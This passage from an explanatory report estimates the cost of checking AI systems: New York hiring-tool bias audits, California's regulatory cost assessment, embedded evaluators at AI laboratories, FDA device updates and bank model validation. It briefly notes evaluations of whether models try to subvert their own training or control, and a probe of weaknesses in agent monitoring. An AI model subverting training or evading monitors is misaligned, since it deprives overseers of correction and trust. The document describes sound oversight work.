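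### Deciding that the law doesn't apply

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The law applies if they rely on the tool's score alone, give the score more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. *Null Compliance* reports that 23 of the 26 employers that replied to its written inquiries said the law didn't apply to them.

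An employer that wants to avoid an audit could give the hiring tool's score slightly less weight. If recruiters do rely on it less, they have to spend more time on each application. If the change exists only on paper, it costs little more than a lawyer's fee, and outsiders can hardly tell whether the change is real.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoid the tools altogether. If the tool saves a recruiter two minutes on each of the 2,300 applications, giving it up adds 77 hours of work, or about $3,100, which is more than the price of a basic audit. An employer would only give up the tool if it expected the audit to bring costs beyond the auditor's fee.

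Publishing an audit might make it cheaper for an employer to ignore the law than to comply, because the audit can become evidence in a discrimination case. If publishing adds a 1% chance of a $500,000 claim, the expected cost of complying rises from $1,950 to $6,950. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting 60 days could cost $90,000. If an employer that ignored the law had a one in 17 chance of that fine, its expected cost would be about $5,300. Ignoring the law would then be cheaper than complying, but without the risk of a claim, complying would be cheaper. The claim and its probability are invented, and the chance of a fine is only loosely based on the comptroller's figures. A company that the city never reviews has a smaller chance of being fined.

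The calculation changes again once the employer has seen the results. If an impact ratio of 0.73 raises the chance of a claim to 5%, publishing it has an expected cost of $25,000, which gives the employer a strong reason to keep it private. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. They also said that many hiring tools, if not most, have ratios below four-fifths, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Employers seem to publish mainly the good results, so the published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

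### California's estimate for three kinds of check

California's privacy regulator had to publish an economic assessment of its draft rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used much the same method as the EU's standard cost model.

| Duty | Hours per business | Hourly rate | First-year cost per business | First-year total |
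|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audit, revenue under $100 million | 750 | $75 | $56,250 | $1.0 billion |
| Cybersecurity audit, revenue of $100 million to $1 billion | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 | $874 million |
| Cybersecurity audit, revenue over $1 billion | 1,250 | $290 | $362,500 | $173 million |
| Risk assessment | 120 | $56.40 | $6,768 | $207 million |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | $91.14 | $21,874–$32,810 | $835 million |

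The totals for cybersecurity audits assume that businesses with an existing security framework pay 30% less. Updates to older privacy rules add $369 million, bringing the first-year total to $3.5 billion. Behnke and colleagues expect the three duties in the table to cost 15% to 30% as much in later years as in the first, for an average of about $1.0 billion a year over ten years.

Nearly three-fifths of the $3.5 billion pays for cybersecurity audits, which a business might need even if it had no AI, so the total overstates the cost of regulating AI. The part for automated decisions is $835 million, and it is the least certain. Industry experts supplied the hours for the cybersecurity audits, but Behnke and colleagues chose the hours for automated decisions themselves, assuming four to six hours a day for 60 working days. They didn't know how many businesses the rules would cover, so they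 averaged three scenarios in which the rules covered a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law. The lowest combination of hours and businesses gives $286 million and the highest gives $1.7 billion.

Very little of even the $835 million pays for checking decisions. Behnke and colleagues price all the work at a software developer's wage, and most of it is notices, opt-outs and answers to consumers' requests for information. The draft also let a business rely on an exception if it offered a human appeal, and each appeal takes time. The bank in the earlier example spent 333 hours a year reviewing contested loan decisions, close to the top of the range here for all first-year work on automated decisions.

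The estimate for risk assessments is low for a different reason. Behnke and colleagues count only 120 hours, for organising and recording the analysis, because they think existing law already requires most of the analysis itself. They acknowledge that a complete assessment typically takes several employees months, so a business that has never done the analysis would face a much larger bill. They also make no assumption about how many assessments a business needs, because they think the first one accounts for most of the cost.

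The assessment puts a value on only one benefit, reduced cybercrime. It found no data for valuing the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so it can't show whether those rules are worth the $835 million.

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, also objected to the draft on legal grounds, arguing that it exceeded the regulator's authority and conflicted with existing rights and exemptions. Behnke and colleagues also estimated that a weaker version covering fewer businesses would cost about $2.4 billion, 31% less than the draft, and that a stricter one would cost about $6.3 billion, 83% more. As with the EU's AI Act, the total cost depends at least as much on how many firms are covered as on how many hours each one spends.

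The regulator's board approved the final text in July 2025. The text omits the term "artificial intelligence", which earlier drafts used, but Goodwin's *California's New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) notes that the rules still affect AI. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and some duties phase in over several years, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. The $3.5 billion estimate was for the cost of the draft, not of the rules now in force.

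### Evaluators inside the AI laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the first such arrangement, in which staff from the consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

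The $1 billion is the largest public figure for outside checking of AI, and it's hard to interpret. It works out at $200 million a year from each company, which would pay for about 345 full-time auditors at $290 an hour, the rate California's assessment gives for the most expensive auditors. But the money is an investment in capacity, which could include training, software and work for other clients, rather than a fee for evaluating one laboratory.

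In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive findings.

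OpenAI followed in November with pilots for four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert their own training or control, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of the tests OpenAI already runs on its models.

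No price appears to be public for METR's work at either company or for the other three pilots. The table roughly estimates the cost of staff time from the number of people and the length of their stay. It uses two hourly rates from California's assessment, $150 for a small specialist firm and $290 for a top one, and assumes full-time work of 2,000 hours a year. The first row is an earlier exercise, listed among METR's publications, in which one METR employee looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents.

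| Arrangement | Hours | At $150 an hour | At $290 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One METR employee at Anthropic for three weeks | 120 | $18,000 | $34,800 |
| Six Apollo Research staff at OpenAI for four months | 4,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Six METR employees at Anthropic, per year | 12,000 | $1.8 million | $3.5 million |

These aren't fees, and a nonprofit such as METR may have quite different costs. The laboratories also have costs that the table leaves out, such as secure workspace and the hours their own researchers spend answering questions. Even so, a few million dollars a year would be a small expense for a company that plans to invest $1 billion in evaluation. The number of people with the skills is probably a bigger constraint than money.

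Critics have objected more to the limits on access than to the cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

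### What drives the price

The scope of an audit has the biggest effect on its cost. A New York auditor divides one selection rate by another, while a Californian cybersecurity auditor has to examine up to 18 parts of a company's defences, which takes 750 hours or more. Apollo Research's question about subversion has no clear stopping point, because finding no subversion in four months doesn't prove that there is none. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims. Both sides would then have a clearer idea of when the work is finished, and so of what it should cost.

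A bigger client costs more to audit, but not in proportion to its size. In California's assessment, an audit of a business with $5 billion in revenue costs 6.4 times as much as an audit of one with $50 million, so the cost falls from 0.11% of revenue to 0.007%. Most of the increase comes from the hourly rate, which nearly quadruples because Behnke and colleagues expect large companies to hire more expensive auditors. The hours rise by only two-thirds.

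Access affects both the price of an audit and what the auditor can learn. Most New York employers lease their hiring tools, and normally neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how the model works. So an auditor can report a ratio of 0.73 without being able to explain it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide much of this, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. An employer looking for the lowest price will presumably choose an auditor who asks for little access or evidence.

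At AI laboratories, outside evaluators see far more than they can publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. This is an improvement on June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, however much the evaluation cost.

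Auditors could charge much more if they were liable for problems they missed. If a New York auditor charging $1,950 faced a 2% chance of a $1 million claim, it would need to add $20,000 to its fee to cover the expected loss. None of the AI laboratories' arrangements seems to make auditors liable in this way. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so its evaluators are paid for their judgement and do not guarantee that the models are safe.

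Using independent auditors also adds to the cost. Behnke and colleagues expect small businesses to have their own staff do the 750-hour cybersecurity audit at $75 an hour, for a total of $56,250. They give about twice that rate for an outside firm, which would raise the total to about $112,500. Conflict-of-interest rules can raise the price further by reducing the number of eligible people. OpenAI's protocols, for instance, include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

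Outside auditors aren't fully independent when the company they audit pays them. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays them. An auditor who charges $1,950 a year and hopes to keep a client for five years risks losing $7,800 in fees over the other four years if the first report displeases the client. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with its contract to pay Accenture directly. A pooled fund would weaken that dependence because no single laboratory could end an evaluator's income. But the laboratories would have to agree on how much to pay in, and Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system for funding this work exists yet.

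## Checking again after every update: medical devices and bank models

An outside audit describes the version of a system that the auditor examined. If a New York employer publishes a bias audit in January and installs a new version of its hiring tool in February, the published ratios describe software that the employer no longer uses. Somebody then has to pay to check the system again, which is called revalidation. Medical device makers and banks both work under US rules or guidance on when to recheck a system, but neither set of documents includes a price for the work.

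### Why a check expires

A new version of the model is the obvious reason to check an AI system again, but smaller changes can matter too. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, which covers AI that drafts hospital records, recommends local review whenever a hospital changes the prompts, templates or thresholds, or moves the tool to a different point in the workflow.

A check can also go out of date when the software hasn't changed. A hospital may replace its scanners, or tax rules may change while a system that writes tax memos keeps applying the old ones. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of published research, warns that after several years the system in routine use may no longer fully resemble the one originally assessed. Performance measured in one place also tends not to carry over to other hospitals, imaging devices or groups of patients, according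 to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

An update can undo the accounting firm's work to prove that checks are unnecessary. In the earlier example, the firm needed 352 faultless audits before it could safely stop checking memos, which would take 176 hours and cost $10,560 at $60 an hour. If the supplier changes the model every other month and the firm starts again each time, the audits cost $63,360 a year. A firm that produces fewer than about 2,100 memos a year would never finish one set of audits before the next update. Starting again is probably too cautious, since a new version usually resembles the old one, but it's hard to know how much of the old evidence still applies.

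### One hospital network, updated yearly or monthly

The basic formula is

yearly cost = updates per year × sites × cost per revalidation + continuous monitoring

Suppose a network of 20 hospitals uses AI to read a million scans a year. After each update, every hospital runs the new version on stored scans with known results, and a specialist examines the cases where the two versions disagree. This takes 50 hours and, at $100 an hour, costs $5,000. Monitoring costs each hospital another $1,000 a month, whether or not the software changes. All these figures are invented.

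| Updates per year | Revalidations | Cost of revalidation | Monitoring | Total | Total per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $100,000 | $240,000 | $340,000 | $0.34 |
| 4 | 80 | $400,000 | $240,000 | $640,000 | $0.64 |
| 12 | 240 | $1,200,000 | $240,000 | $1,440,000 | $1.44 |

Going from yearly to monthly updates multiplies the revalidation cost by 12 and the total cost by about four. The network could save money by testing each version thoroughly at one hospital and briefly at the others. If the main test cost $20,000 and each brief check $500, an update would cost $30,000 instead of $100,000. That works only if the hospitals have similar scanners and patients.

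The network could also skip some updates. Suppose each month's improvements to the model, once installed, save the network another $5,000 a month in repairs and damage. Updating rarely saves on tests but leaves the hospitals with an older model for longer. The best number of months between updates is

T = √(2C/g)

where C is the cost of retesting the whole network and g is the monthly saving that each further month of improvement brings. (Factory managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.) With C = $100,000 and g = $5,000, the answer is about six months. Retesting and the savings lost by waiting then cost $380,000 a year together, compared with $460,000 for yearly updates and $1.23 million for monthly ones. If the cheaper test brought C down to $30,000, the best interval would be about three and a half months. An urgent safety fix shouldn't wait for the next scheduled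 update, of course, and the whole calculation depends on the network being free to refuse one.

### What monitoring involves

Monitoring can reveal a change that nobody announced. For AI that drafts clinical notes, *A prebill control plane* suggests taking a periodic sample of finished records and having a clinician or records specialist mark each factual statement as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. The unsupported-statement rate is

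unsupported / (supported + unsupported)

If a reviewer samples 40 notes a month with ten statements each and finds 380 supported, 12 unsupported and eight indeterminate, the unsupported rate is 12/392, or 3.1%, excluding the indeterminate statements. At half an hour per note and $50 an hour, the review costs $1,000 a month. The hospital would set a limit in advance and investigate, restrict or pause the tool if the rate exceeded it.

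A sample that size detects only large changes. The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, so a rise from 3% to 4% could easily be chance, while a rise to 8% would stand out. The real margin is probably wider because errors tend to cluster in the same notes. The hospital would need about 12 times as many statements, at $12,000 a month, to measure the rate to within half a point.

### What hospitals spend, and whether small ones can afford it

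Published figures on these costs are hard to use. *Paying for clinical AI* advises health systems to count engineering, validation, monitoring and oversight as well as the vendor's bill, but this advice doesn't include amounts. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found few formal economic evaluations of healthcare AI, and reports that the usual economic models often leave out the costs of continuous retraining and monitoring. These models can therefore overstate the returns from AI.

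*Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean study of AI that predicts deaths in intensive care, assumes a total implementation cost of about $890 per admission and doesn't list checking separately. The developer supplied this figure, with reference to Korean fees of about $54 a day for remote patient monitoring. Hill and Roadevin's figure for British breast screening, £3.89 per scan on top of the licence, is similarly broad.

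A small hospital also has fewer scans over which to spread the cost. The table uses the invented costs from the network example.

| Scans per year at one hospital | Cost per scan, yearly update | Cost per scan, monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $3.40 | $14.40 |
| 50,000 | $0.34 | $1.44 |
| 100,000 | $0.17 | $0.72 |

The small hospital would pay $17,000 a year with yearly updates, which it could perhaps afford, and $72,000 with monthly ones, which could easily exceed what the AI saves.

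A small hospital that can afford to test an update may still have too few patients to test it well. At the detection rate in the AI group of Sweden's MASAI trial, a hospital that takes 5,000 mammograms a year would have about 32 cancers to test on. If the new version flags 90% of them, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the hospital can't tell a good version from a noticeably worse one. Using three years of stored scans would narrow the margin to six points, but older scans are less representative of current patients and equipment. Comparing the old and new versions on the same scans also helps. A small hospital would probably do best to pool its scans with similar hospitals, or to rely on a larger hospital's test and check only that the software works with its own machines.

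### How US law treats a changed device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised 1,357 AI devices by 5 December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), based on their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can go through the De Novo process.

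A maker can fix a small bug without asking the FDA. But a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k), or a supplement if the device has premarket approval. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists these fees for 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027:

| Submission | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Twelve at the standard fee |
|---|---|---|---|
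| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | $343,836 |
| Real-time supplement to a PMA | $44,571 | $11,143 | $534,852 |
| 180-day supplement to a PMA | $95,510 | $23,878 | $1,146,120 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 | – |
| Original PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 | – |

The 510(k) fee is 10% higher than the year before. A planned agreement between the FDA and the industry would lower submission fees for domestic firms from fiscal 2028, according to an FDA presentation. The fees don't cover the maker's work to test the change and prepare the submission.

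The wait may be a bigger obstacle to monthly updates than the fee. Analysts at the investment firm BTIG estimate that 510(k) clearance took an average of 156 days in the first half of 2026, about a week longer than before (MedTech Dive, 2026). If every monthly update needed its own 510(k), the maker would have about five under review at any time, and hospitals would always be about five months behind. The FDA reports that it missed its goal for the total time to decide on 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2024. A draft of the next agreement would lower that goal from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032 (MedTech Dive, 2026).

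Reported review times depend a great deal on which days are counted. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers premarket approvals filed in fiscal 2025 that didn't need an advisory panel. By the end of June 2026, the agency had decided 73 of them, 71 within its goal of 180 "FDA days". FDA days exclude time when the application is on hold while the company answers questions, but a maker planning a release has to wait through that time too. BTIG's average for original approvals in the first half of 2026 was 599 days, although a few very slow cases raised it.

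### Clearing a set of changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress gave device makers a way to avoid repeated submissions. Under the U.S. Code, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission. If the FDA accepts the plan, later changes consistent with it don't need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, so a maker can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it later.

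The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. The maker must also set criteria in advance for accepting a change, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology.

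An update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows how this works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the process:

1. The plan, which the FDA authorised with the original device, set out the permitted types of change and the method for testing them.
2. The developers retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training.
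3. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (how often it correctly identifies people with and without the disease) as the original.
4. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

The fixed targets in the third step matter because "no worse" usually allows a small margin. If each version could be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the last, a model could lose ten points over five updates and still pass every comparison. A fixed minimum stops that decline. The law has a similar safeguard for later submissions. A maker may use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under the plan.

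Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twelve passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Few makers would produce twelve bad versions in a row, but one that updates monthly needs a stricter test or more test cases to keep its yearly risk as low as that of a maker that updates once a year.

These plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised that year (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. If the same share applied to all 1,357 devices, about 226 would have plans, but the true number is probably lower because many of those devices predate the 2022 law. The share among new devices may have risen since the FDA issued its guidance.

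### What the plan moves, and what it leaves with hospitals

With a plan, the FDA reviews the method once, and the maker then runs the tests and decides whether each update has passed. The maker avoids later fees and months of waiting, but the FDA doesn't examine the results before the update reaches patients. The maker also has a financial interest in a pass, like auditors who hope to keep a client. Criteria fixed in advance limit the maker's discretion, and the FDA can require it to give notice if the device doesn't function as intended.

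The plan does not reduce the cost of local checks. Suppose 500 hospitals use a device and each spends $5,000 to revalidate it after each update. An update then costs the hospitals $2.5 million, about 100 times the 510(k) fee that the maker avoids. If the plan leads the maker to update monthly instead of yearly, the hospitals' total rises from $2.5 million to $30 million a year. Many hospitals would presumably skip the local test instead.

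The maker may update too often for its customers, because it doesn't pay for their tests. If the maker's own test costs $100,000, including the hospitals' tests raises C in the square-root formula to $2.6 million and makes the best interval between updates about five times as long. This assumes that the maker values the improvements as much as all the hospitals do, which is probably an overestimate. A contract could narrow the difference between the two intervals by making the maker pay for local tests, or by letting hospitals stay on an older version for a fixed period.

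### How banks validate their models

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as setting loan terms, estimating losses and detecting money laundering. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", which means critical review of a model by qualified people who are independent of its developers and have enough standing to get it changed.

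The three regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and divides validation into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: do the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense?
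- Outcomes analysis: do the model's estimates match what later happened?
- Ongoing monitoring: does the model still work as customers, products and markets change?

A validator of a credit model might question why it ignores a borrower's other debts, compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and monitor whether the gap widens in a recession.

The new guidance is more flexible. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, notes that it defines a model more narrowly. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no fixed schedule for validation, which depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also refers to a 2025 clarification that the earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year, which suggests that some had thought it did.

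Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank is therefore freer to spend less on validation, but it also has more responsibility for judging how much is enough.

### Rationing the validators' time

The guidance advises banks to match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure (for example, the size of the loan portfolio it affects) and its purpose. A bank may do little more than list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. The guidance doesn't give hours or costs, so the figures in this example of a bank with 400 models are invented.

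| Tier | Models | Work per model | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 400 hours every year | 16,000 |
| Medium | 120 | 150 hours every two years | 9,000 |
| Low | 240 | Five hours of monitoring a year | 1,200 |
| All | 400 | | 26,200 |

If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, the bank needs about 13 validators. It would need 80 if it validated every model as thoroughly as the high-tier ones. At $100 an hour, sorting the models into tiers cuts the yearly cost from $16 million to $2.6 million.

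Frequent updates can undo much of that saving. If ten of the high-tier models started to change monthly and each change needed a full validation, the total would rise to 70,200 hours, enough work for 35 people. A bank could instead do one full validation of each model a year and spend 40 hours on each of the other 11 changes, cutting the total to 30,600 hours, or about 15 people. The shorter review is only safe if the bank knows what changed, and banks often depend on a supplier for that information.

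A bank that assigns tiers one model at a time may overlook what the models share. If 50 low-tier tools depend on the same data or underlying model, one bad update could affect all of them. The guidance advises banks to assess this combined risk as well as the risk of each model.

### When the supplier changes a general-purpose model

A bank that builds a tool on a general-purpose language model may not control when the supplier changes the model. If the supplier replaces the old version on a fixed date, the bank can't recheck the tool at the interval that suits it best, and it can't compare the two versions afterwards unless it has saved the old one's answers. A change without notice is worse because the bank has to discover it through monitoring.

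Repeating a standard set of test questions is a cheap way to detect a change. With the token counts from the memo example, running 500 questions costs about $100 at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, so a weekly test costs about $5,200 a year. Marking the answers can cost much more. If a person at $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each answer, one round takes 83 hours and costs $5,000. If software can narrow these to 50 answers whose meaning has changed, marking them costs $500. The test won't reveal problems on questions that nobody thought to include.

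The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess how banks use these systems. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

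According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use of AI after a material change. It may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks when it relies on "third-party or continuously updated models". This is realistic, since a bank can't spend 400 hours validating a model that changes every few weeks. But the framework sets no requirements, so each bank has to decide which changes are material and how small a check is enough.

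The rules are clearer about who is responsible. The April guidance describes validating models bought from vendors as important, even though the vendor may not disclose the code, data or methods. The bank can use its own staff or hire outsiders, but it is responsible for the work either way. In September, the regulators proposed guidance on suppliers more generally. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) concludes that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in carrying out regulated banking activities.

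Many banks pay for similar tests when a model they all use is updated. If 200 banks each spend $50,000 to check the same new version, they spend $10 million in total. A shared test that cost $1 million and covered half of what each bank needs to know would reduce the total to $6 million. The banks would still need their own tests for the other half, because one bank may use the model to answer customers and another to look for fraud. If the shared test was poor, all the banks would also miss the same faults.
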